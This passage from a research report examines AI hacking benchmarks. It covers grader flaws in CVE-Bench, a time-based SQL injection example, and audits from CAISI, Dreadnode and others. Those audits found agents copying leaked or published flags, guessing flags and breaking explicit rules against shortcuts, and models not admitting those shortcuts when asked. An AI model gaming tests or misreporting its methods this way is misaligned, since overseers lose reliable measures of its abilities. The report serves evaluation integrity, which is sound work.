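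LLM-BERT's performance also changed, although its win rate held steady. It won 52.2% of episodes on the 172.19.0 range and 129 of 250, or 51.6%, on the new one. But its wins averaged 12.9 steps on the familiar range and 29.2 on the new one, so a tighter step limit would have produced a clear drop in its win rate. Some of that difference may come from the choice of familiar range, since ReAct also needed the fewest actions on 172.19.0.

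The evidence indicates that language-model agents can work with addresses they have never practised on, and in this experiment one of them handled such addresses much better than most of the trained agents did. Their results may still depend on the address.

### One new range and unequal agents

All the results on new addresses come from one held-out range, the sixth. Ondřej and colleagues repeated the conceptual agent's test with 100 random seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, but every repeat used that same range. Judging by ReAct's records, results on a seventh range could differ a good deal.

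The agents also had different advantages. MAML practised for 150 episodes on the test network before its 350 scored episodes, and Reptile was the only other agent to practise there. Only DDQN received the complete list of actions in advance. The conceptual agent had hand-written rules that removed pointless actions, extra rewards to guide its learning, and 331,000 training episodes, compared with DQN's 5,000. ReAct had the prior knowledge of a large language model. The researchers acknowledge these differences and present the study as a comparison of complete designs. We can't tell from it how much of ReAct's lead over the conceptual agent comes from the way each handles addresses.

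Adding more held-out ranges would take little work. Stratosphere IPS, the laboratory that develops NetSecGame, describes in its *Configuration* documentation a setting that draws new addresses at the start of an episode and keeps the connections between networks. The setting is off in the example task in Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame*. Even when a tester turns it on, the addresses stay the same unless the agent also requests new ones when it asks for a reset, so the tester should check the logs to confirm the change.

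Random addresses once made it hard to repeat an episode exactly. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0* announces a version that lets an agent get the same addresses again by passing a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. A tester could draw 50 seeds, run every agent on the same 50 networks and compare the agents' results on each one.

### Making an agent independent of addresses

One way to prevent the problem is to hide addresses from the agent or make them useless as clues. NASimEmu (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023), an older simulator for training attack agents, shuffles the identifiers of machines and network segments at the start of every episode so that agents cannot memorise them. Evolve-CTF similarly renames identifiers in program source code.

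Shuffling may not be enough, because an agent's neural network can give each machine a fixed slot in its input. If the first machine always goes into the first slot, the network learns separate rules for each slot, and the slot number acts like an address. Janisch and colleagues compared a network of this kind, with slots for up to 30 machines, to one that applies the same calculation to every machine and then combines the results. The second network had 4,684 adjustable parameters, compared with 77,294 for the first.

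The two designs did about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on. On new networks with a different layout and size, the design that applies a shared calculation to every machine did better on average, whether it was trained on small networks and tested on larger ones or the reverse. The averages come from six training runs in each case. Because layout and size changed together, the result suggests that the shared calculation helps agents transfer to new networks in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of identifiers.

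Defensive agents can have the same weakness. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) trained agents to protect a simulated company in a public competition. The simulator represented the network as a row of bits, with a fixed group of bits for each machine. A perfect score was 0, and damage made the score more negative. Their best entry, which took second place, scored −57 in their own tests. Its score fell to −172 when they swapped the names and operating systems of two servers without changing the attack path.

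Giving the attacker extra paths through the network did much less harm, with a score of −71. The agent therefore performed better after a change in the network's structure than after an exchange of two machines' identities. However, the exchange changed more than names, because the agent had learned to place decoy services on particular machines, and those decoys work only on the right operating system. A simple rule-based defender scored within a few percentage points of its original result on all the changed networks, but it was far worse than the trained agents throughout.

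Another approach is to train agents on so many different networks that memorising one is of little use. For *NASimJax*, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) built a generator that varies the connections between network segments, the machines' operating systems and their vulnerable software, and checks that the attacker can still reach the goal. When agents were tested on networks they had not trained on, training on sparsely connected networks gave better results than training on dense ones, even when the test networks were denser than any in training. The kind of variety in the training set can therefore matter as much as the amount. A generator that changes every address but keeps one layout would still let an agent memorise the layout.

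### Intrusion detectors that learn the attacker's address

Researchers who build intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for signs of attack, have dealt with a similar problem for years. They often train detectors on traffic recorded in a test network, where most attacks may come from one machine. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which most recorded attacks come from one part of the network, so the detector may learn to recognise that range of addresses instead of the attacks. This is a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the task. Arp and colleagues found spurious correlations of some kind in 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed.

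The effect of removing addresses from a detector's input depends on the data. In *A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2019), doing so reduced performance considerably on a dataset from 2012 but only slightly on one from 2017.

A more recent case shows why it is risky to infer from the data alone that a model depends on addresses. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, audited 3.6 million traffic records from a network of internet-connected devices. Excluding one type of attack that involves many machines by design, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single address, 192.168.8.120, which a detector could have used as an easy shortcut. Yet when they removed the addresses and other machine identifiers and retrained one of their models, its score fell only from 88.4 to 88.1 out of 100.

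Other features of the recording could also reveal the answer. The team that made the dataset recorded each type of attack in a separate period. When Roy and Minu gave the same model timestamps together with measurements of traffic behaviour, it scored 99.3, compared with 92.6 for the behaviour measurements alone. A detector trained on those timestamps would have learned when the attacks took place, which would not help it detect attacks on other dates.

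Retraining without a feature also tests something different from changing the feature after training. The drop from 88.4 to 88.1 shows that a new model could do almost as well without machine identifiers. The original model may still have relied on them and might have failed if the attacker had moved to another address. The direct test for an already trained hacking agent is to renumber the network and run the agent again without retraining it.

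## How does a grader tied to one server or one log entry miscount?

A grader may check one server, one log or one file and treat a change there as proof of an attack. If an agent causes the change without attacking anything, the grader records a failure as a success. The opposite error happens when a real attack takes a form that the grader doesn't check for, or damages the grader itself.

### Task validity and outcome validity

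Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill the tester wants to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task.

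Suppose the task is to make the invented spare-parts shop send a request to the server at 172.20.0.9. If the shop has a public button that sends a request to any address a visitor types in, anyone can complete the task, so the task lacks task validity. If the agent can contact 172.20.0.9 directly and the grader can't distinguish its request from one sent by the shop, the grader will record a success although the shop did nothing, and the test lacks outcome validity. Task validity also fails if a fault in the shop makes the task impossible, and outcome validity also fails if the grader misses a real break-in.

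Many graders compare a system's state before and after an attack. The checklist requires these graders to recognise every state that a successful attack could produce, to check parts of the system that should stay the same, and to look for a change complex enough that a trivial action is unlikely to cause it.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found task-validity flaws in seven and outcome-validity flaws in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline customer-service tasks, because the correct response to those requests was to leave the database unchanged. Cybench met every check of both kinds, but CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, later found that agents in its own tests had read a flag from a configuration file.

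### A server that anyone could contact

One of CVE-Bench's eight goals is to make the web application's server send a request to a forbidden "outbound" server. This attack is called server-side request forgery. A company's web server can often reach internal systems that outsiders can't, so an attacker who controls where it sends requests can use that access.

In the first version, the grader checked only whether the outbound server had received a request. The agent's instructions contained the server's address, and the agent's container shared a network with the server, so the agent could contact it directly. In Zhu and colleagues' early code for one task, the outbound server accepts connections on every network interface.

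*CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes pilot runs in which an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept passing a task that should have been hard. The developers found the fault when they investigated these passes. The intended attack required the agent to build a malicious website, but the agent had contacted the outbound server directly.

In Zhu and colleagues' original paper, the reference attack for this task creates a file on the target and does not involve outbound requests. But the grader accepted any of the eight goals, so one loose check made the whole task easy. Adding goals lets a grader recognise more real attacks, but each new goal is also another possible shortcut.

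In version 2.0, the outbound server accepts traffic only from the web application, so an agent must make the application send the request and no longer passes by sending it directly. The change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

The developers fixed this by changing the environment, but they could instead have made the grader check who sent each request. The invented task record specifies a request "from the shop", but that wording helps only if the harness verifies the sender.

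### A log entry for a command that never ran

The other major repair concerns time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query but can't see the results. The attacker can still learn the database's contents by adding a condition such as "if the first letter of the password is A, wait five seconds" and timing the reply. Repeating this with other conditions reveals the password letter by letter. In MySQL, a common database system, the command for waiting is SLEEP.

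CVE-Bench's first grader looked for a SLEEP clause in the database's log. The log shows the queries that the database received, but a database doesn't necessarily run every part of a query. Suppose an agent gets the invented shop to send this one:

```
SELECT * FROM customers
WHERE name = 'nobody' AND SLEEP(5)
```

If no customer has the name "nobody", the condition is false whatever comes after AND. The database skips the SLEEP command and replies at once, so the attacker learns nothing from the timing. The log still contains the word SLEEP, so the old grader would have recorded a success.

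The new grader requires the agent to extract data from a particular column of the database. This is much harder to do by accident because the agent has to complete the attack. The change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist paper describes the whole fall as overestimation, but part of it may have happened because the new check also requires more of the agent. An agent that really made the database wait, but ran out of steps before it had read the column, would have passed before and now fails. To measure the old grader's errors alone, the developers could have kept the original goal and checked how long each query took.

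### Percentage points or relative changes?

A fall from 40% to 30% is 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. *CVE-Bench v2.0* doesn't specify which measure it uses. The introduction to the checklist paper rounds the larger figure to 33% and calls it absolute, meaning percentage points. It doesn't label the 10%, though that figure is probably on the same scale.

If these figures are percentage points and the success rates cover all 40 tasks, neither figure matches the number of affected tasks. A fall of 32.5 points would be 13 tasks, but the SQL repair changed nine, which could lower the rate by at most 22.5 points. A fall of 10 points would be four tasks, but the outbound repair changed three. The larger fall also can't come from the results in the original paper, because no agent there passed more than 25% of tasks.

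There are several possible explanations:

- The developers may have calculated the rates over a subset of tasks.
- The old faults may have affected more tasks than they counted. The WordPress example in the original paper, for instance, also includes a check for outbound requests.
- If they ran the agents again after each repair, ordinary variation between runs could have added to the fall. "Up to" picks out the largest fall, which makes this more likely.

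The figures are therefore best read as percentage points over an unstated set of tasks. They show that the faults were large, but we can't correct an old CVE-Bench score by subtracting them. OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the first version, so some of those passes may have depended on the old checks. We can't tell how many from the published figures. *CyberEvolver* uses version 2.1.0 because of these faults.

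Version 2.0 also fixed smaller errors. In two tasks, the grader had counted a failed login as a success. In the payroll application, an attacker could open the administrator's page without logging in. The containers now generate secrets at run time instead of using hardcoded ones.

### The right effect by the wrong route

CAISI found a different problem when it searched the records of its own tests in late 2025. It used a private version of CVE-Bench with 15 tasks, some from the public set and some new. The agent was supposed to exploit a particular known flaw and cause a specified effect on the target server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding, but the grader checked only for the effect.

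In one task, the agent was supposed to exploit a flaw by sending a specially formatted request that would put the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead streamed random data to the server until it stopped responding. The grader recorded a success, although the agent had not used the flaw.

CAISI found such passes by GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the faults were in the tasks. CAISI used a language model to search the records and had people check every successful case it flagged. The search may have missed some cases, and the models had different numbers of attempts, so the results don't show which model does this most often or how much it raised their scores.

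Some other attempts failed. Several models edited their own copy of the target's source code, apparently to make the server easier to attack. The server was running a separate copy, so the edits did not affect it or the score.

### Should an unintended attack count?

A grader should arguably count an attack that succeeds through a flaw the tester didn't have in mind, because a real attacker needs only one way in. In CVE-Bench's "zero-day" setting, the agent isn't told which flaw to use, so failing it for finding another would be odd. For example, AutoGPT used SQL injection through the payroll application's login form, and the developers counted it. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of such tests, notes that most of them grade the outcome and not the method, because an attack can take so many forms.

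*Ulysses* (2026) also grades by effect, on 25 web-application flaws. Its harness reruns the agent's finished exploit against a live copy of the application and checks for the intended effect. This shows that the exploit works, but a different flaw could produce the same effect.

The opposite view is that an unintended attack shouldn't count when the score is supposed to measure a particular skill. Flooding a server with data can work against many unprotected servers, whatever other flaws they have. If ten tasks each ask the agent to take down a different server, one command might pass them all, and the ten passes would together provide only one piece of evidence about the agent's skill.

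Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) take this stricter view in *ExploitGym*. Their test has 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn them into an attack that runs unauthorised code. The harness creates a new flag for each target, and the agent must retrieve it. A second AI agent then reads the full trace and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. Attacks that use an easier flaw or copy a known public exploit fail.

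A judge of this kind can also make mistakes. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the ExploitGym developers used two models as judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed on 94% of 313 tasks. They disagreed on about 19 tasks, which is enough to matter when the best agent solved 157 in all. The judges could also agree and both be wrong, and both were among the models the benchmark tested.

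*CyberBinGym* (2026) has a more mechanical check for attacks on compiled programs. The agent's input must trigger the target failure in the vulnerable version of the program but not in a version where the developers have fixed the flaw. An attack through another flaw would normally affect both versions and so fail the check. The same method would probably have caught GPT-4o's flood of random data, since fixing the endless loop wouldn't stop the flood. For full exploits, *CyberBinGym* also requires a flag and an audit of the trace.

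Testers can also remove the unintended routes in advance. Three CVE-Bench tasks use the same version of LoLLMS, a web application for running language models, so an attack meant for one could also solve the others. In version 2.0 of the benchmark, the developers restricted or disabled parts of the application in each task so that an agent could not solve all three at once. This lets the grader keep checking only the effect, but it makes the target less like the real application.

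An unintended break-in should count if the tester wants to know whether the agent can compromise this server. If the score is meant to measure skill at a class of attacks, the break-in should count only if it belongs to that class. By that standard, AutoGPT's login attack is evidence of skill at SQL injection, even though it used a different injection from the published one, but the flood is not evidence of skill at exploiting malformed requests. A harness can record an attack's effect and the flaw it exploited separately, so readers can use the result that fits their question. An agent that contacts the outbound server directly fails by either standard, because it has not attacked the application.

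### When an attack breaks the grader

Bulanek (2026) reports errors in the other direction in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*. Bulanek, the founder of Penetrify, a company that sells automated penetration tests, was evaluating an agent on CVE-Bench. In some runs the agent reported serious flaws, but the grader crashed before returning a result, and the harness recorded the missing result as a failed attack.

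The report describes three ways this can happen:

- In the LoLLMS tasks, the grader looks through the list of running programs so that it can restart the application. An attack can leave behind a "zombie", a program that has ended but is still on the list. The grader can't read the zombie's command line, and crashes.
- To check whether an attacker can run code, the grader opens a command shell, which first runs the commands in its start-up file. If the attacker has added a long pause to that file, the grader waits until a 120-second limit stops it.
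- Some steps have no time limit. In one test the grader was stuck for hours.

Bulanek reproduced the first error without an AI agent. The benchmark's own reference attack passed on a clean target. After Bulanek created a zombie by hand, the attack still met its goal, but the grader crashed and the harness recorded a failure.

CVE-Bench's published design makes such errors plausible. In the original paper, the grader runs in the same container as the application so that it can monitor the target continuously. The early code includes the grading service and the LoLLMS grader that Bulanek names. In the task based on Zabbix, a network-monitoring program, the grader runs under the same user account as the application, and that account owns the grader's files, so an attacker who took over the application could probably change or stop the grader. The evidence for the three specific bugs, however,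 comes from Bulanek's report.

The bugs also seem to be in the repaired benchmark. Bulanek quotes a check for running code on the target, a goal that isn't among the original eight but is on *CyberEvolver*'s list for version 2.1. The repairs for version 2.0 had already dealt with a related problem, in which results could depend on whether the application or the grader finished starting first.

It is less clear how often real attacks go uncounted. Bulanek's main example is a LoLLMS task where the grader returned no verdict in two runs. The agent had reported serious flaws in both, but its own report doesn't prove that it achieved one of the goals. In other LoLLMS runs, the grader worked properly and recorded a failure because the agent had found a flaw but hadn't achieved any of the goals.

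Bulanek's claim that the grader fails "precisely when the attack succeeds" is stronger than the evidence, because a failed attack can also leave a zombie behind. Bulanek gives no corrected score, and the 13% that the report cites as the best published result was long out of date by September 2026. If an agent passes 90% of the tasks, the grader can have wrongly failed it on at most the other 10%.

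Bulanek's most important proposed fix is to give the harness a third result besides pass and fail. If the grader crashes, the harness should record that there is no verdict and stop so that someone can investigate. Time limits on each step would prevent the long waits.

This kind of error can be large, as an example from outside hacking shows. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its graders check for particular elements on live web pages. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, lowering one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

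### What happens when both errors occur

Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. Let *s* be the share of attempts that really succeed, α the share of failed attempts that the grader passes, and β the share of successful attempts that it fails. The recorded pass rate is then:

recorded pass rate = *s*(1 − β) + (1 − *s*)α

Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.2. An agent that really succeeds in 60% of attempts scores 52%, while one that succeeds in 30% scores 31%. The weaker agent's score is almost right, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 30 points to 21.

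The error rates may also differ between agents. If stronger agents disrupt their targets more, as Bulanek suggests, their successes are more likely to crash the grader. With β = 0.5 for the stronger agent, β = 0.05 for the weaker one, and α still at 0.1 for both, the weaker agent would rank first, scoring 35.5% to the stronger agent's 34%.

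## How do agents get answers stored in the test or published online?

A grader can check the flag correctly and still pass an agent that never attacked the target. The expected flag for the invented spare-parts shop is FLAG{copper-lantern-41}. If that flag stays the same in every run, an agent can copy it from a file left in the test environment or a solution published online, or recall it from a solution in the model's training data.

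Public solutions are common for tasks taken from hacking contests. After a contest, players and organisers often post write-ups that explain how to solve each task, and many write-ups include the flag.

### How to tell where a flag came from

The best evidence of how an agent got the flag is usually the point in the trace where the flag first appears. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this point to classify passes.

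| Source of the flag | Where it first appears | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| A file left in the environment | Output of a command on the agent's own workstation | Removing the file |
| A public write-up | A web page or download | Cutting off the internet |
| Training data | The model's own text, with no earlier source | Planting a new flag for each run |

A flag that first appears in the model's own text may come from memory, but a model can sometimes work out the answer in its reasoning, for example by decoding a short message. Replacing the flag is a stronger test. If the tester plants FLAG{velvet-anchor-07} in the shop and the agent still submits the old flag, FLAG{copper-lantern-41}, it must have got the old flag from somewhere other than the shop. If it submits the new flag, it read that flag during the run, but possibly from a leaked file.

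Changing the flag also doesn't stop an agent from copying the method in a published write-up. The agent can follow the steps, carry out the attack and collect the new flag. This shows that it can follow instructions for the attack, but not that it could have discovered the attack itself.

Testers can set traps for agents that read stored answers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding random values in parts of the environment that an honest solver has no reason to open. If the shop's harness had a fake flag in a configuration file, an agent that submitted that flag would reveal that it had read the file.

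Asking the agent whether it took a shortcut is less reliable. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that, when asked, the models it tested did not consistently admit to attempted shortcuts and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either.

### How much do models remember?

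In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models had memorised the answers to reverse-engineering tasks, in which the player has to work out what a compiled program does. They gave each model only the task's description, without the program or any tools, and asked for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, which is probably two flags, since the published percentages fit a set of 27 tasks. GPT-5 produced none exactly, but 25.9% of its answers shared at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. These partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags often contain words related to the task, which a model could guess. On NYU CTF Bench, a set of harder competition tasks, no model gave an exact flag and at most 3.3% of answers were partial matches.

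The researchers also renamed tasks or reworded their descriptions, then reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The pass rate fell by at most 5 percentage points on picoCTF and by between 7.7 and 30 points on the NYU tasks. Some of this fall is probably due to chance, since an agent that solves a hard task once may fail on a second try. The researchers couldn't measure that effect because they ran each configuration only once. Memorised flags are an unlikely explanation, since the pass rate fell more on the NYU tasks, whose flags the models didn't seem to have memorised.

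*AICrypto* (2025) compares 85 cryptography challenges that have official solutions online with 65 that have no official solution. Models tended to do worse on those with official solutions online. This suggests that published solutions did not raise scores much, but the challenges that have them may be harder. An agent can also download a flag instead of remembering it. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) caught an agent installing a public software package that contained every flag in the NYU set.

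### CAISI's search of its Cybench records

CAISI distinguishes answers that a model learned in training from answers that an agent obtains during a test. An agent with internet access can look up a solution published after its model was trained, so using a recent benchmark doesn't rule out the agent finding answers during the test.

In its late-2025 review, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 passed a Cybench task using an online solution, and one in which o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded write-ups with an ordinary command-line tool and searched them for "HTB", which matches the flag's format. The search returned a flag, which GPT-5 submitted in its next turn.

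Agents in CAISI's tests read a flag from a configuration file where it had been left by accident. Cutting off the internet would not have stopped them from reading it.

Agents also tried to guess flags by combining words from the task. Every model that CAISI checked did this on at least one Cybench task, but no guess was right. A correct flag with no visible source is therefore unlikely to be a guess.

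In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models read each trace along with the intended solution and rated their confidence, from 1 to 10, that the agent had used a shortcut. CAISI reported the cases in which the average rating was at least 5.

In their overview of the review, Hamin and Edelman report that the agent passed because of a shortcut in 0.3% of all Cybench logs, and they call this a lower bound. The total number of logs includes failed runs. If each of the four cases was a single run, CAISI had searched between about 1,100 and 1,600 Cybench logs.

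In April 2026 Stein, Brown and colleagues published a second estimate in their Meerkat study, which audited several benchmarks. They found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench traces, or 3.4%, involved searching for public write-ups or overwriting tests. All 16 came from four models. The total excludes failed runs, so the percentage would be higher than CAISI's even if both studies had examined the same traces.

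### Dreadnode's experiment with three prompts

Three months later, researchers at the security company Dreadnode reported much higher rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. Thirteen of the tasks were cryptography problems, and all 23 came from contests held between 2022 and 2024.

Each agent worked in an isolated container with a command line, Python and tools for searching the web and reading pages. The target ran in a separate container. A run ended after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, whichever came first.

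Every model attempted every task once under each of three prompts:

- The baseline prompt had no instruction about shortcuts.
- The standard prompt told the agent to solve the task by exploiting the actual vulnerability. It also told the agent not to take the flag from configuration files or other parts of the test set-up, and not to search the internet for the flag or solution.
- The severe prompt warned that the test was monitored. It listed forbidden actions, such as searching for write-ups and reading the harness's files, and said that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct flag.

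This made 1,518 attempts. The researchers excluded 23 of them because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without acting under the standard prompt.

The audit of the traces had four stages. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first read each trace and classified the agent's actions. In early checks it had missed signs of shortcuts in traces of more than 100 messages, so a program then searched every trace for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a contest in a web search or a command to read a flag file. Where the two results differed, the model reviewed the action again in context. A person settled the remaining differences and checked the model's lower-confidence verdicts.

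A command to read a flag file can be part of a real attack. An agent that sends the command to the target through a vulnerability is doing what the task asks, but one that runs it on its own workstation is looking for a stored answer. The auditors also allowed searches about general techniques, but not for the particular challenge.

The study calls all such shortcuts cheating and reports three measures. The pass rate counts every correct flag. The clean solve rate, which the paper calls the solve rate, counts only passes with no sign of a shortcut. "Cheat propensity" is the share of all attempts in which the agent tried a shortcut, whether or not it passed.

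| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| All passes | 210 (41.5%) | 204 (42.2%) | 185 (36.6%) |
| Clean solves | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Passes with a shortcut | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Attempts with any shortcut | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

At baseline, 78 of the 210 passes, or 37.1%, involved a shortcut. Only one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, never tried one, and it passed none of the tasks at baseline.

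### What the agents did

In one baseline run, Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages analysing a program, then recognised that the task came from GlacierCTF 2023. It searched for a write-up, downloaded the organisers' collection of solutions and opened a script that contained the flag.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter that blocked one page of a web application. It then searched for the challenge by name and learned from a write-up that an extra slash in the web address would get past the filter. It used this trick to complete the attack itself. A new flag for each run would have stopped Opus from copying the answer, but Sonnet could still have used the trick.

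The stricter prompts reduced web searches more than other shortcuts. Attempts that involved searching the web for solutions fell from 161 at baseline to 76 under the standard prompt and 25 under the severe one. Attempts that involved looking for answers in the test environment rose from 15 at baseline to 29 under the standard prompt, then fell to 20 under the severe one. Seven models that had not looked there at baseline did so under the severe prompt.

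Some agents referred to the rule and then broke it. Under the severe prompt, Qwen 3.6 Plus was trying to find two different inputs that a hash function turns into the same value. It found a write-up and reasoned that it should not read the write-up. About 80 messages later, still without an answer, it opened the write-up and used the pair of inputs from it.

That pair came from published research on the hash function. A search for the function's known weaknesses would have counted as legitimate and might have led to the same pair. So whether a search counts as researching a technique or looking up an answer can depend on how it is worded.

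In a summary for Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the prompts increased cheating in four models, but according to the full paper, such increases could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, from 7 tasks at baseline to 16 under the standard prompt, but its sessions under that prompt were also unusually long.

### Why are the estimates so far apart?

The headline figures of 0.3%, 3.4% and 33.0% measure different things, but readers can use Dreadnode's counts to calculate its baseline result on the same basis as each earlier estimate.

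| Estimate | What it counts | Earlier result | Dreadnode baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes with a shortcut, as a share of all runs | 0.3% | 78 of 506, or 15.4% |
| Meerkat | Passes with a shortcut, as a share of all passes | 3.4% | 78 of 210, or 37.1% |

The gaps are still about fiftyfold and elevenfold. Web access probably explains a large part of the gap with CAISI. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through general command-line and Python tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine and tools for reading pages. Of the 167 baseline attempts with a shortcut, 161 involved the web. Only 15 of the 506 attempts (3.0%) involved looking for answers in the test environment, although agents without web access might have done that more often.

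Dreadnode also used a broader definition than CAISI, which counted only passes that resulted from the shortcut. Dreadnode counted a search for a write-up even if it returned nothing, so if the agent then solved the task unaided, the auditors still recorded a pass with a shortcut.

The models also differed between the two studies. CAISI's set included older models such as GPT-4o, and CAISI found successful look-ups only by GPT-5 and o3. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model named in both studies, and neither found it using an online solution. Dreadnode also tested only medium-difficulty tasks, while CAISI's results cover all 40 tasks.

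Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions in earlier tests may have discouraged shortcuts. This doesn't explain CAISI's low figure, because its Cybench prompts had not told agents that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

AISI's results fall between these estimates. AISI counts attempts, as Dreadnode does, but its tasks have rules about what is allowed. Every model it tested sometimes tried a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's study, the same model tried shortcuts on 56.5% of tasks at baseline, 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe one. The tasks and tools differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the variation comes from the test setup.

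The type of shortcut also depends on the set-up. Web searches were the most common shortcut in Dreadnode's tests. Milner and colleagues, who used a different harness and four sets of tasks, attributed 151 unsupported passes to exposed flags and only 17 to memory or look-ups.

At baseline, Dreadnode measured what agents do when they have a search engine and no rule against using it to find solutions. Without such a rule, it may be unfair to the models to call this cheating, but looking up solutions still undermines the score. Contestants in the original competition could research techniques online but couldn't read write-ups, because none existed yet.

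### Were scores really inflated fivefold?

Kouremetis and colleagues say that shortcuts inflated scores by up to five times. The figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed 10 tasks at baseline but solved only 2 cleanly. The calculation assumes the model could not have solved the other 8 without shortcuts.

The results under the other prompts suggest otherwise. Each cell below gives all passes, then clean solves, out of 23 tasks.

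| Model | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10, 2 | 11, 9 | 8, 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7, 2 | 10, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9, 3 | 11, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19, 8 | 20, 20 | 14, 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19, 15 | 17, 17 | 16, 16 |

GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks at baseline. It solved 9 cleanly under the standard prompt and 7 under the severe one, so the baseline count overstates its ability by a factor of about 1.1 or 1.4. Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks cleanly under the standard prompt, more than it passed at baseline, even counting the passes that used shortcuts.

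Across all models, clean solves rose from 132 at baseline to 174 under the severe prompt. The comparison between baseline and the standard prompt is even clearer without Grok 4.20. The other 21 models had almost the same number of passes, 205 at baseline and 204 under the standard prompt, but their clean solves rose from 130 to 174.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. When neither of two runs involved a shortcut, the result on a task changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. Over 23 tasks, the difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of √(23 × 0.189), or about 2.1 tasks, so a model's total can easily differ by four tasks from one run to the next. For all 506 attempts, the same calculation gives a margin of about 19 if the results are independent, which is less than half the rise of 42.

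The unknown quantity is the share of shortcut passes that the agents would have achieved anyway. If we call it *w*, then:

estimated unaided pass rate = (clean solves + *w* × passes with a shortcut) / attempts

Setting *w* = 0 gives the clean solve rate of 26.1%, and *w* = 1 gives the pass rate of 41.5%. If the severe prompt did nothing except stop agents from using answers they didn't need, the 42 extra clean solves would make *w* 42/78, or 0.54.

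This figure is rough because something else also changed between the runs. Clean solves rose from 7 to 15 on the task noisy-crc and from 4 to 11 on randsubware. No baseline pass on either task had involved a shortcut, so the rise can't come from passes that the auditors had discounted. The severe prompt may have made agents work harder, or the models or test conditions may have changed.

The value of *w* also varies greatly between tasks. Agents passed frog-waf six times at baseline, always with a shortcut. They also passed it six times under the severe prompt, and five of those passes were clean, so several models could evidently solve the task without a shortcut.

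Three other tasks, partial-tenacity, failproof and robust-cbc, had 20 baseline passes in total, all with shortcuts. Under the severe prompt they had four passes, none of them clean. Most of the baseline passes probably depended on published answers.

The pass rate can thus overstate an agent's ability because it counts answers the agent looked up. The clean solve rate can understate ability because it discards tasks the agent could have solved on its own, and this can distort comparisons between agents. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each passed 19 tasks at baseline, but GPT-5.5 had 15 clean solves and Opus had 8. Under the standard prompt, Opus had 20 clean solves and GPT-5.5 had 17, so Opus's low baseline figure reflected how often it searched for solutions more than how well it could hack.

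The clean solve rate can also be too high, because it includes any shortcut that the auditors missed. In particular, an agent that remembered a flag from training and submitted it could have received a clean solve, because Dreadnode's categories cover web searches and looking for answers in the environment but not recall from training, and the judge is instructed to treat a guessed flag as legitimate.

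### What this means for published scores

Kouremetis and colleagues say shortcuts may go unnoticed in developers' own reports. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all test hacking ability, but none reports auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic had reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6.

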